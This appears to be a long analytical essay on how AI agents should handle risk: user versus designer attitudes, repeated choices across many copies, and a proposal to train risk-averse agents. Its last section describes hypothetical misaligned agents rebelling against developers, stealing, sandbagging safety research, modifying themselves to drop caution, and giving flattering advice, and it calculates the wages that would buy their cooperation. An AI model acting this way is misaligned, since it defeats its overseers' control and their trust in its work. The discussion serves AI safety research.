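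Many writers say that users and designers share responsibility for what an artificial agent does. But the agent can't be a proxy for both when one would save one person for certain and the other would gamble on saving three. Thoma argues that this conflict also makes shared responsibility harder to defend, because someone held responsible for a choice has some claim to have it made from her perspective. When cautious cars cause more deaths in total, it seems unfair to blame designers who built them to reflect their users' judgement. When a risk-neutral rescue centre saves nobody, it seems equally unfair to blame a local coordinator who would have saved one person.

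Users and designers could still be responsible for different things. For example, a designer might be responsible for the range of settings on offer, and a user for the setting she picks. This only works if the user has real control. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while a test driver was supervising it. Investigators named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. But Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that she had enough support to properly be held morally responsible. They warn that developers may be tempted to avoid liability in a similar way, by having users approve an agent's plans at the last second.

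### Copying users or offering fixed settings

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, compare two designs. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude its developer fixed in advance, and users choose a tool from a menu, as they might choose a retirement fund. Thoma uses "proxy" more broadly, to include agents that act for designers.

The case for copying the user's attitude to risk is strongest when the agent represents its user to other people. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name will misrepresent her if it is much bolder or more timid than she is. The case is weaker for a tool that only has to produce good results. Developers can also combine the two designs, for instance by letting an agent copy its user within limits, or by starting it with a default attitude that moves only part of the way towards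 the user's.

Good results, control and predictability don't always go together. A user who controls every investment may choose badly, and if she knows little about investing, she may not be able to predict how her choices will turn out. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that fixed settings have considerable advantages. A developer can test a small number of tools thoroughly and publish how each one performs. A travel agent's record might include the percentage of flights its users missed and the average time they spent in airports. Much less of this evidence will be available for an agent that behaves differently for each user.

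They also want developers to rule out some attitudes altogether. A financial assistant that put a client's savings into lottery tickets would be reckless even if the client liked long odds. Caution can also lead to recklessness. For example, a car whose passenger is desperate not to be late might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. They offer no general threshold, because what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and the setting. They defend such limits partly on the grounds that the limits protect developers from legal and reputational damage. That gives developers a reason to impose the limits, but doesn't show that the limits serve the user.

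### What users can report about themselves

An agent has to find out a user's attitude to risk before it can copy it. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against the obvious method, which is to have her choose among hypothetical lotteries. In a 2002 experiment by the economists Holt and Laury, people were more cautious when they would really receive the money, and their caution grew with the stakes only when the payoffs were real. Which of two people appears more cautious can even depend on how they are asked.

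Simply asking people how willing they are to take risks seems to work better. Dohmen and colleagues did this in a survey of about 22,000 Germans and found that the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general attitude. Track records, such as whether people smoked and how many traffic offences they had committed, helped to predict how they would behave in experiments with real payoffs. Detailed accounts of past decisions are less useful, because people forget the alternatives they turned down and remember the surprises.

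Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest that users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and that developers match them to one of five types of agent. The most cautious type might get its user to the airport six hours before an international flight, and the boldest one hour before. Each agent would then adjust to its user's behavior separately in travel, money and other areas. Separate adjustments matter because a single underlying trait explained only about 60% of the variation in the German respondents' attitudes across areas of life. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still needs testing.

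A rating of 3 out of 10 suggests that a user is cautious, but it doesn't show whether she violates the independence axiom, since an REU agent and a CARA agent could both fit that rating. A developer could tell the two apart using choices like those involving $40 and $100, but these are the hypothetical lotteries that Clatterbuck and colleagues distrust. They think that most people depart from expected utility theory, but that no rival theory describes everyone, or even one person in every situation. They therefore advise developers not to build REU or any other theory into an agent as the truth about its user. So the evidence that users are cautious supports building cautious agents, but it gives a developer little reason to think that a particular REU agent matches its user.

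### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

Often the agent will know nothing about the user's attitude to risk. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's view, from later work, that when we choose for someone else, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume they have the most cautious attitude within reason. In Buchak's example, a driver discovers that the rear seat belts in her car are broken. She would need her passengers' permission to drive them without fixing the belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late.

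Buchak suggests that someone can reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half, but not much more than that. An REU agent with this attitude has r(0.5) = 1/6 and, if its utility is linear in dollars, values the coin flip for $100 at $16.67. The agent in the running example values the flip at $25, so it would not be cautious enough to serve as Buchak's default.

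Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's principle accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. If a financial planner is more cautious than his client, the client loses a chance of extra income, which is worth as much to her as income she already has. Anyone who treats the loss as more important than the missed gain is already averse to risk. A developer choosing a default risks making the agent either too cautious for its users or too willing to take risks, so Buchak's principle can't settle the choice without assuming the caution it recommends.

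The seat belt example may also be persuasive partly because of the stakes. Being injured is much worse than being late, so even a risk-neutral driver might fix the belts. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* mentions a counterexample from Hecht in which caution is the worse default. If someone is too badly off to have a decent life, and only a gamble could give her one, it may be right to take it for her.

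Buchak's other instruction, to use a person's attitude to risk when we know it, is also controversial. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* argues that whether we should defer to the attitude depends on what kind of attitude it is. The patient in the earlier example would rather lose two years of life for certain than risk losing eighteen. Suppose a doctor takes the gamble for her and she loses nothing. If her caution was only a way of pursuing more years of life, the doctor got her everything she wanted, but if she also valued not being exposed to the gamble, the doctor deprived her of something even though it turned out well. The usual arguments for respecting someone's wishes clearly apply in the second case. In the first, the argument would have to be that she is entitled to decide how others pursue her goals as well as what those goals are.

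### Choosing for groups and for future people

An agent that acts for several cautious people can't respect their caution just by being cautious about the total they receive. Mogensen shows this with Allais's lotteries, and we can build a similar case from the running example. Suppose an agent manages money for Ana and Ben, who each value every dollar equally and have r(p) = p². It must choose between two plans. Under either plan, one of four equally likely tickets determines what each person receives.

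| | Tickets 1 and 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 | Value to that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan E, Ana | $100 | $40 | $40 | 55 |
| Plan E, Ben | $0 | $100 | $0 | 6.25 |
| Plan F, Ana | $100 | $100 | $0 | 56.25 |
| Plan F, Ben | $0 | $40 | $40 | 10 |

Ana and Ben both prefer plan F. But on every ticket, the two plans pay the same pair of amounts and differ at most in who gets which. An agent that adds up the money on each ticket and then applies a risk function to the totals will be indifferent between them, however cautious it is. To respect Ana's and Ben's attitudes, it must first work out what each plan is worth to each of them, then combine the results. Mogensen thinks respecting people's attitudes requires this order, but he points out that it conflicts with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes determines what we should do. The conflict arises because the outcomes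 of the two plans seem equally good on every ticket.

The difficulty is greater for people who do not exist yet. Buchak argues that decisions that mainly affect future people, such as those about climate policy, should be very cautious because we don't know what attitudes to risk those people will have. Pettigrew concludes from a refined version of Buchak's principle that someone who wants to maximise total welfare and has to be very cautious might prefer voluntary human extinction, because humanity's survival is a gamble that could go terribly. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to doubt the way of setting priorities that leads to it.

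Mogensen objects that our choices also affect who will exist. If someone exists in only some of a gamble's outcomes, we can't say what the gamble is worth to her, because that would require a level of welfare for her in the outcomes where she never exists. The method that works for Ana and Ben therefore doesn't work in such cases. We could still apply a cautious risk function to total welfare, but as Ana and Ben's case shows, this isn't the same as respecting each person's attitude to risk. The objection removes one argument for caution about the far future, but it doesn't show that we should be risk-neutral about it.

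### How far the human analogy goes

People who think human attitudes to risk are permissible usually have in mind someone choosing for herself, who bears the cost if she is too cautious with her own money. When an agent is too cautious with a user's money, the user bears the cost, so a closer comparison is a human professional such as a financial adviser or a doctor. Professionals have some freedom. A doctor doesn't have to order every test an anxious patient requests, and the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks a decision-maker may reasonably refuse to let a terrible outcome happen on his watch. But the doctor's freedom comes from his judgement, and the decision-maker's comes from his responsibility for the result. An agent of the kind Thoma describes bears no responsibility, so if anyone can claim this freedom, it is probably the developer.

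A person's attitude to risk may also be more than a habit. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* gives the example of someone who always takes the left of two identical heads of lettuce. A friend who shops for her has no reason to copy this habit. But if her attitude to risk is part of her character, or more like a resolution about how much weight to give to bad results, we might have a reason to respect it. Even then, she may be happy for someone who acts for her to take more risks than she would.

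A model's caution could easily be more like the lettuce habit. The model might have picked it up from human writing that recommends playing safe. Or safety training might have penalised harmful answers more than overcautious ones, so that a tendency to avoid dangerous requests spread to good gambles. A developer could test for the second cause by giving the same lotteries to the model before and after safety training. If only the later version takes the sure $40, and nobody intended this, its caution is probably a side effect of that training.

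The developer could also tell the model that its two choices violate independence, and see whether it stands by them for the same reasons when the question is reworded. If it does, that would be only weak evidence of a settled attitude, because the model might be repeating arguments from its training data.

However, the origin of an agent's attitude to risk doesn't settle whether a developer may change it. People also get much of their caution from their upbringing, and this doesn't entitle anyone else to change it. But a person has authority over her own life, whereas the decision whether to risk a user's $40 belongs to the user, or perhaps to a regulator, and not to the agent. Thoma notes that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was hers to make, so retraining the agent doesn't override the agent's authority. It can override the user's authority if she chose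 a cautious agent and the developer makes it bolder without asking her. Leaving a cautious agent unchanged can also override her authority if she asked for a bold one.

This argument would need some revision if the agent had interests of its own. Thoma limits her discussion to systems that bear no moral responsibility, but a being can have interests without being responsible for anything, as infants do. If an AI system could fare well or badly and preferred safe prospects for itself, that preference would give us a reason to be cautious on its behalf. It would not entitle the system to be cautious with a user's money, just as a fund manager's anxiety about her own pension does not entitle her to keep her clients' money in cash.

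Retraining might still wrong such a system. If its caution were only a means to other goals, a new attitude could serve those goals just as well. If it valued safety for its own sake, retraining would take away something it cared about, or stop it from caring. The developer would then have a reason to leave unchanged how the system treats risk in its own affairs, and to teach it to apply the user's attitude when it acts for her, as human professionals are expected to do for their clients.

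### One user's retirement savings

The analogy with human decision-makers holds best when an agent manages one person's money and only she bears the result. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab showing how $10,000 would have grown in three model portfolios between 1970 and 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
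| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

Suppose a saver studies these figures and chooses the conservative portfolio. She knows she will probably end up with less, but she doesn't want to risk losing nearly half her savings just before she retires. She has thought about her attitude to risk, and the money and the decision are hers. If the agent moved her into the aggressive portfolio because it had the highest expected value, she could object even if the market then rose.

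The designer's perspective is less persuasive here than in the rescue example. A rescue service can reasonably aim to save as many people as possible, but a saver hires an agent to look after her own retirement. Even if moving every saver into stocks increased their total wealth, those who retired after a crash would receive nothing from those who did well.

The agent still has to work out what she is cautious about. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that someone who takes the safe option in every separate investment will almost certainly end up with much less. If the saver mainly fears being poor in retirement, the agent may serve her better by accepting more risk while she is young. It should ask how she feels about different sums at retirement, not only about next month's losses. If she also can't bear to watch her savings fall along the way, the agent should consider that preference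 too.

None of this requires the agent to violate expected utility theory. An expected-utility maximiser that is cautious enough about money could make the saver's choice for her, but a maximiser of expected dollars could do so only if she restricted its options. An REU agent might also suit her, but only if it happened to be about as cautious as she is.

The case for an REU agent would be stronger if the saver made both choices in the running example and stood by them once she understood the conflict. Even then, she might not want the agent to copy her completely. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that users may not want an agent to match their own behaviour if they think it could do better. She might want it to be as cautious as she is about a bad retirement, but not to turn down a free forecast or pay a fee to reverse its own plans. The developer would have to ask her about those cases separately,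 because her choice of portfolio doesn't show what she would want in them.

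## How repeated choices and many copies change the answer

Caution that seems reasonable for a single gamble can look foolish when the results of many gambles are added together. A saver retires only once, so she can't count on other retirements to make up for a bad one. But many AI agents make the same kind of choice repeatedly, and a developer can run a thousand copies of one model that all choose at the same time.

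### A thousand coin flips

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy chooses between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. The company keeps all the money, so it receives $40,000 if every copy takes the sure amount. If every copy takes the flip and the coins are independent, the total has a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $50 × √1,000, or about $1,581. The total falls below $40,000 only if fewer than 400 coins land heads, which has a probability of about one in ten billion.

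For the REU agent with r(p) = p² and utility linear in dollars, a lottery's value is again the average of the worse result from two plays. For a bell curve, this is about 0.564 standard deviations below the mean. An agent that judges the total values the thousand flips at about $49,100 and takes every one, but it values a single flip at $25 and would refuse it. The discount for risk falls from half the mean to less than 2% of it because the mean grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

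Far fewer flips would be enough to make this agent gamble. It values seven flips at $276.68, less than a sure $280, but eight at $321.45, more than a sure $320. So even a developer who knows the agent's risk function can't predict whether it will gamble unless they also know which choices it adds together.

### When the coins land together

If a single toss decides all thousand flips, the total is either $100,000 or nothing, so the same agent values it at $25,000 and refuses. Zhao similarly argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that someone who would refuse a single bet that wins $200 or loses $100 has no reason to accept a hundred such bets if one toss settles them all.

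A much weaker correlation between the gambles can have the same effect. Suppose every copy relies on the same estimate that its gamble has an even chance of success, but the true chance is either 70% for all of them or 30% for all of them, with both cases equally likely. Each gamble still pays $50 on average, and the correlation between any two results is only 0.16. But the total will be close to either $70,000 or $30,000. The REU agent values this prospect at about $39,600, so it takes the sure $40,000. Running more copies wouldn't change its choice. More copies average out the luck of individual gambles but not the error in the shared estimate, so the value per copy never rises above $40.

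Copies of one model could easily share errors like this. They have the same weights, so if gaps in the training data lead one copy to overrate a supplier, the others will probably overrate it too. They may also use the same instructions and price data. A fraudster who finds an offer that fools one copy can send it to all of them. Two human buyers can also make the same mistake, but they usually differ more in what they know and how they learned it. A developer could measure how strong the effect is by giving the copies past decisions with known results and checking how often they go wrong on the same ones.

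The calculation that favours risk neutrality for designers assumes that the cases are independent. Thoma imagines a designer who settles 100,000 of the lane choices described earlier at once. If the cars stay in their lane, they kill 300 people on average. If they change lanes, they kill 200 on average, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. But if all the cars run the same software, and it underestimates the risk of a crash by half, changing lanes kills about 400.

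An estimate that is wrong on average needs correcting whatever the agent's attitude to risk. In the 70%-or-30% case, the average is right, so a risk-neutral agent would still take every gamble, and shared errors don't show that it is mistaken. But with shared errors the gambles are no longer almost certain to pay off in total, and that near-certainty was the reason for a cautious agent to act as if it were risk-neutral.

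### Samuelson's result

Some cautious agents refuse the thousand flips even when the coins are independent. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 values one flip at $37.99. Its expected utility depends on the average of exp(−αw), and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For independent gains X₁ to Xₙ,

E[exp(−α(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] = E[exp(−αX₁)] × … × E[exp(−αXₙ)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the certainty equivalent of the whole set is the sum of the certainty equivalents of the individual gambles. The CARA agent values the thousand flips at $37,989, so it prefers the sure $40,000, even though the flips are almost certain to pay more.

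In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that people misread the law of large numbers when they say that an insurance company reduces its risk by insuring more ships, or when they refuse a favourable bet but agree to a long enough series of such bets. Each extra ship adds to the spread of the company's total losses, and only the spread relative to the total shrinks.

Samuelson's conclusion follows by reasoning backwards. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser would refuse a particular bet at any level of wealth. Then it would refuse the last bet in a series of such bets, whatever had happened in the earlier ones, so it would prefer the series without that bet. The same reasoning applies to each earlier bet in turn, so it would prefer no bets at all to the full series.

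A CARA agent meets the condition exactly, because its aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. Many other agents don't, such as one that maximises the expected square root of its dollars, which refuses the flip when it has less than $22.50 and takes it when it has more. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets, each unacceptable alone, is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, describes the claim that doing so violates the theory as a conjecture to which Ross and others found counterexamples.

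The table shows what each agent would pay for the flips if it started with nothing and judged the total.

| Agent | One flip (instead of $40) | 1,000 independent flips (instead of $40,000) | 1,000 flips on one toss (instead of $40,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REU, r(p) = p², utility linear in dollars | $25 | $49,108 | $25,000 |
| Maximises expected square root of dollars | $25 | $49,987 | $25,000 |
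| CARA, α = 0.01 | $37.99 | $37,989 | $69 |
| Risk-neutral about dollars | $50 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The REU agent and the square-root agent behave almost identically here, although of the two only the square-root agent maximises expected utility. Of the three risk-averse agents, the CARA agent is the least cautious about a single flip but by far the most cautious about the totals.

Zhao calls agents like the CARA agent extraordinarily risk-averse, and the description fits at high stakes. With α = 0.01, the agent would rather lose $500 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,000. Forethought, which recommends CARA as a training target, sees an advantage in the same mathematics, because a sophisticated AI with these preferences wouldn't reason its way out of its caution by thinking about the long run or its copies.

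### The long-run argument

If nearly everyone would accept the thousand flips together, perhaps a rational agent should accept each of them. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues similarly against Buchak. Under common assumptions about planning and how to frame decisions, a rational agent chooses according to its attitude to whole courses of action, and over a long series of choices REU recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. A defender of REU can relax these assumptions, but Thoma argues that the theory then no longer captures a steady disposition towards risk, as with the agent that accepts eight flips together but refuses each one separately.

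Zhao applies the argument to moral choices. Suppose a rescue official can either save four of ten trapped hikers for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all ten and a 50% chance of saving none. Over 100 such rescues, the gamble has only about a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than the safe option. Zhao argues that anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer the riskier options across a long series, as long as they do better on average, the risks are independent and no single choice dominates the total. The choices needn't be alike, so the argument applies to the varied decisions of an ordinary life. Zhao then claims that in each choice we should pick the option that belongs to the series we prefer.

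The last claim is the hardest to defend, because an agent can prefer the whole series of gambles and still prefer the safe option each time. Suppose the REU agent faces the thousand flips one after another and sees each result before the next choice. At the last choice only one flip remains, so it takes the $40. It can foresee this at the previous choice, so it is again deciding about a single flip and takes the $40. The same reasoning applies at every earlier choice, so the agent ends up with $40,000 and passes up a plan it valued at $49,108. In the earlier example with two coins, the same conflict cost it $1.25.

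Zhao's solution is resolute choice, which again requires the agent to turn down $40 that it would rather have. Zhao replies that someone who never lets long-term preferences govern present ones is hardly thinking of herself as a person who lasts through time. It is less clear why a software agent should have to think of itself that way. Zhao also concedes that someone near the end of life, with few choices left, may have no reason to act neutrally. The square-root agent doesn't need a plan, because once it has more than $22.50 it would accept each flip on its own.

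Copies that choose simultaneously have a coordination problem instead. If no other copy flips, a flip adds only $25 to the REU agent's valuation of the total, so each copy takes the $40. If two others flip, a third flip adds $40.63, so the copy should flip too. No copy has a reason to change its choice if all of them take the $40 or if all of them flip, though by their own standards it is much better if all flip. Zhao recommends following the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. For copies of one model, the developer can give them all the same instruction.

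*Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (Wilkinson 2021) concludes that long-run arguments do not defeat theories that allow risk aversion. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) says that an REU agent may still disagree with a risk-neutral one if the two options have the same average, if the agent gives special weight to certainty, or if there are too few repetitions.

Even a large number of choices can be too few. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a rescuer can save one person for certain or take a 1-in-37 chance of saving 38. Wilkinson says that 1,000 repetitions are enough for an agent with r(p) = p² to prefer the gamble. By the formula used above, the agent would need about 16,500, because the gamble saves only one thirty-seventh of a life more on average. When two options are this close in expected value, a cautious agent may have good reason to stay cautious over any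 number of choices it is likely to face.

### What one copy's choice reveals about the others

Wilkinson's later paper also contains an argument that doesn't rely on plans. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an option by what choosing it would indicate as well as by what it would cause. If many others think as you do and face similar choices, your taking a gamble is evidence that they will take theirs, so you are in effect choosing between many gambles and many sure things. With finitely many others, some agents will still prefer the sure things. But Wilkinson notes that several leading theories of cosmology imply an infinite universe with infinitely many similar decision-makers. In that case, the gambles do better with probability 1.

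The argument applies to moral choices, where benefits to distant strangers count as much as benefits to people nearby. A user who only wants her own money managed well has no reason to care what her agent's choice implies about other people's agents.

The argument requires one agent's choice to be strong evidence of what many others will choose, and the results of those choices to be sufficiently independent. Copies of one model meet the first condition without an infinite universe, because they run on the same weights, but the similarity that makes them choose alike can also make them fail together. Wilkinson allows for some dependence by using a version of the law of large numbers that requires the correlation between results to fade towards zero for more and more distant decision-makers. That is plausible for strangers in other galaxies but much less plausible for copies, because the thousandth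 copy resembles the first as closely as the second does. In the case where the gambles either all have a 70% chance of success or all have a 30% chance, every pair of results has a correlation of 0.16, so the correlation never fades.

### When to judge choices together

The $49,100 valuation only matters if someone receives the total. If the 1,000 copies work for 1,000 different users, about 500 of them will get nothing. If an REU user values her flip at $25 and her agent gives up a sure $40 for it, she is worse off by her own standards, and other users' winnings don't make up for that.

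The users could agree beforehand to share the winnings equally. Each would then receive about $50, with a standard deviation of only $1.58. An REU user would value her share at $49.11, and a CARA user with α = 0.01 would value hers at $49.99. The CARA user would refuse a thousand flips of her own but accept a thousandth of everyone's, because each extra flip of her own adds to the risk she bears, and sharing divides the total risk among all the users. An insurance company with many shareholders makes large risks tolerable to each of them in the same way.

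Copies might also have resources of their own. Forethought points out that a copy could value $5 for another copy as much as $5 for itself, or not value it at all. An REU copy that valued both equally would judge the thousand flips together, while one that valued only its own money would consider only its own flip. A CARA copy would refuse in either case if the flips were independent. But when an agent manages other people's money, the question is who receives the gains and bears the losses, not how much the copies value one another's money.

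Even when one company owns all the copies, one copy's gains can offset another's losses only if the copies share their money. If the company gives each copy a separate budget and cancels the project of any copy that runs out, each copy should treat a loss that empties its budget as the end of its project, unless the company lets the copies move money between budgets.

The agent must also be able to survive its losses along the way. Consider again the bet that wins $200 or loses $100. After 100 independent bets, the chance of being behind is only about 0.04%, as long as the agent can always cover its losses. Suppose instead that it starts with $100 and must stop when it has nothing. The chance q that it eventually goes broke satisfies

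q = ½ + ½q³,

because it either loses at once or wins and then has three stakes to lose. The solution is about 62%. With a starting balance of $1,000, the chance is q¹⁰, or about 0.8%. So a well-funded agent can reasonably accept a series of bets that would probably ruin a poor one, even if both have the same attitude to risk.

Reinvesting the winnings is more dangerous. Suppose an agent can stake $40 on an even chance of $100, then the $100 on an even chance of $250, and so on. Each round raises its average holding by a quarter, so an agent that is risk-neutral about dollars keeps staking everything. After ten rounds the average is about $373, but the agent has nothing in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The long-run argument doesn't apply because it concerns independent gambles whose results add up, and here one loss ends the series. All three risk-averse agents in the table would refuse the first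 round.

People rarely meet the conditions for judging choices together. Thoma observes that a human rescue coordinator will usually not face such a dramatic choice more than once. People make many small choices as well, but a career, a house or a pension can easily outweigh all of them. If the REU agent were offered a further choice between a sure $40,000 and a coin flip for $100,000, it would take its thousand small flips and still refuse the large one. A person also can't spread the loss from a failed career across a thousand others who chose the same path.

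An agent that looks after one person's pension is in much the same position, so it has the same latitude to be cautious on her behalf. The comparison does not justify caution in an agent that makes thousands of small, independent purchases for one large company. If each copy of that agent refuses its coin flip, the company gives up about $10,000 for every thousand choices to avoid a risk it would hardly have noticed.

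## Choosing what to aim for

The case for caution with one person's pension and boldness with a large company's purchases assumes the agent is trying to do what its developer intended. If it has learned some other goal in training, its attitude to risk also affects whether it will turn against the people it works for.

Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill make this point in the proposal Forethought published in June 2026. They recommend training agents to maximise expected utility while being risk-averse about resources such as money and computing time. Their target is the CARA rule, under which each extra dollar adds less utility and total utility never reaches 1. They intend this risk aversion as a failsafe in case developers' attempts to give agents good goals fail.

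### The price of cooperation

Suppose an agent ends up wanting to make as many paperclips as possible. If it starts making them openly, its developer will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to escape human control. Thornley and MacAskill would give it something to lose by paying it a wage for as long as it cooperates. It could spend the wage on paperclips, after some vetting.

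In their main example, the agent thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it control of everything and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. The developer offers it $x to cooperate, but the agent thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developer will pay. With α = 0.01, controlling everything has a utility of almost exactly 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. The agent cooperates if

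0.51(1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires exp(−0.01x) to be less than 0.01/0.51, so x, the present value of all the agent's future wages, must be more than 100 × ln(51), or about $393.18. Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394. If the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 11 cents a day is enough.

If p is the chance of payment and q is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment must be more than

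(1/α) × ln(p / (p − q)).

If p is 90% instead of 51%, the price falls to $81. When p is only slightly above q, halving the gap between them raises the price by about $69. If q is at least as high as p, no payment is enough.

A risk-neutral agent requires a far larger payment. Even if it is sure of being paid, it will give up a 50% chance of everything only for more than half of everything. If it thinks payment has a 51% chance, it needs more than 0.5/0.51 of everything, or about 98%. Thornley and MacAskill point out that such an offer would be ruinous and would leave a hostile agent well placed to seize the rest. The agent also might not believe the offer, and if it thought the chance of payment was below 50%, even an offer of everything would be too little.

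The table gives the smallest payment that would make each agent cooperate.

| Agent | If it is sure of payment | If it thinks payment has a 51% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral about dollars | 50% of everything | 98% of everything |
| REU, r(p) = p², utility linear in dollars | 25% of everything | 96% of everything |
| Maximises expected square root of dollars | 25% of everything | 96% of everything |
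| CARA, α = 0.01 | $69 | $393 |

The REU agent is cautious, but it would still need a large offer to keep it from rebelling. It values the rebellion at 0.5² = 0.25 of everything and the offer at 0.51² = 0.2601 of $x, so $x must be at least 0.25/0.2601, or about 96%, of everything. Probability weighting lowers the value of both gambles, and by nearly the same proportion when their probabilities are close. Even a much more cautious agent, with r(p) = p¹⁰, would need 82% of everything.

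The square-root agent needs the same share as the REU agent even though it maximises expected utility, so turning an REU agent into an expected-utility maximiser might not make it any safer. The CARA agent needs little money because its utility has a ceiling, so once it has a few hundred dollars, the rest of the universe adds almost nothing. An REU agent with r(p) = p² and the CARA utility curve would need even less, about $325. The safety argument therefore supports a ceiling on utility, but doesn't by itself support the independence axiom.

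### How much caution is enough

Even if a ceiling on utility makes an agent safer, Thornley and MacAskill explain that making the agent too cautious would backfire, because it would prefer a small, near-certain theft to a larger but less certain wage. Suppose the agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, it values cooperating at about 0.50 and stealing at 0.09. Raising α to 0.1 makes it more cautious, and it then values cooperating at 0.51 and stealing at 0.63, because $10 already gives it most of the utility it can get.

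The recommended agent has the same weakness on a slightly larger scale. With α = 0.01, it would rather steal $73 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of any wage, however large. Making payment more reliable would help. If the agent were 99.9% sure of receiving $394, it would steal only if the theft were worth about $455 or more.

A developer can also choose a much smaller α. Thornley and MacAskill consider α = 0.000001, which makes an agent roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. The table compares this value with the one in their main example and an intermediate one, with the chance of successful rebellion again set at 50% and the chance of payment at 51%.

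| α | Value of a coin flip for $100 | Payment needed for cooperation | The same payment as a daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $37.99 | $393 | $0.11 |
| 0.0001 | $49.88 | $39,318 | $10.77 |
| 0.000001 | $50.00 | $3.93 million | $1,077 |

The last two agents take the coin flip over the sure $40, so they would look risk-neutral in an ordinary test of caution. A developer can therefore have an agent that is almost risk-neutral with everyday sums but still has a price far below half of everything. The drawback is that if each copy of the agent cares only about its own pay, the developer has to pay every copy, and a thousand copies with α = 0.000001 would cost more than $1 million a day. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the labour of very powerful agents would be worth much more than this, and that the developer could defer much of the payment until it was richer. They add that an agent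 that turned out to have good goals would spend its wages on things people value.

### Why not a rule like REU

Thornley and MacAskill also explain in an appendix why they prefer CARA to its rivals, including rank-dependent rules such as REU. They note that CARA, unlike these rules, satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a CARA agent is immune to the usual money pumps. The REU agent could lose only small amounts in the running example, but its violation of independence matters more if it gives the agent a reason to change itself.

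The REU agent knows that it will abandon its plan to take the second flip, so it would pay up to $1.25 beforehand to make its later self risk-neutral. If it expects to face a thousand such flips one after another, it values being risk-neutral throughout at about $49,100 and staying cautious at $40,000, so it has a much stronger reason to change. If a developer leaves the agent's caution in place as a safety measure, the agent might remove it or build a successor without it. A CARA agent never gains in this way from changing its later self's attitude to risk.

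Their other reasons are more practical. A CARA agent doesn't become bolder as its savings grow, and it ignores independent risks it faces elsewhere. If a CARA agent with α = 0.01 takes the coin flip over the sure $40, the trainer knows it has made a mistake. If an REU agent does so, the trainer can't tell whether it is mistaken or is correctly allowing for its other gains and losses, and so doesn't know which answer to reward.

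Thornley and MacAskill say that only CARA and risk-neutral agents ignore independent background risks. This is true among expected-utility maximisers, but agents with weighted-linear utility and exponential weights also ignore these risks. However, their preferences violate stochastic dominance for large prizes, so they would be a poor target.

### Getting useful work from a cautious agent

A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would cost the company facing a thousand coin flips about $10,000 if it treated the company's money as its own. Thornley and MacAskill reply that their proposal concerns the resources under the agent's own control. Hedge funds similarly employ traders who are cautious with their own savings, but pay them in a way that encourages bolder trades with the fund's money.

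For example, the company could pay the agent a 1% commission on what it earns. The agent would then choose between a sure 40 cents and an even chance of $1 or nothing. It values the gamble at 49.9 cents, so it would take the gamble for the company. The same commission would not change the REU agent's choice, because that agent values the gamble at only 25 cents.

The commission must cover losses too. An agent that received 1% of gains and paid nothing towards losses would accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $200 for the company. The payment formula that Thornley and MacAskill propose for training includes fines as well as rewards.

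It may also be hard to keep the two attitudes separate. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained open models towards CARA with α = 0.01. They found that in Google's Gemma models, some of the caution carried over to money for a user. If the same happened in a deployed agent, the company would lose some of the gains the commission was meant to secure.

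Paying an agent with wrong goals could make it more useful. Such an agent might deliberately do badly at safety research that would reduce its chances of taking over. If doing the research well would lower those chances from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral agent would want almost 2% of everything as compensation. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that the CARA agent would want only $1.99.

This assumes that the developer can recognise good research. If the agent receives its wage whenever people accept its advice, it has a reason to give advice that sounds convincing. A cautious agent would be especially reluctant to risk its wage by telling people an unwelcome truth. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for such work later, once people can evaluate it, as well as auditing samples and having another AI criticise the results. With a five-year delay, the $394 becomes about $633.

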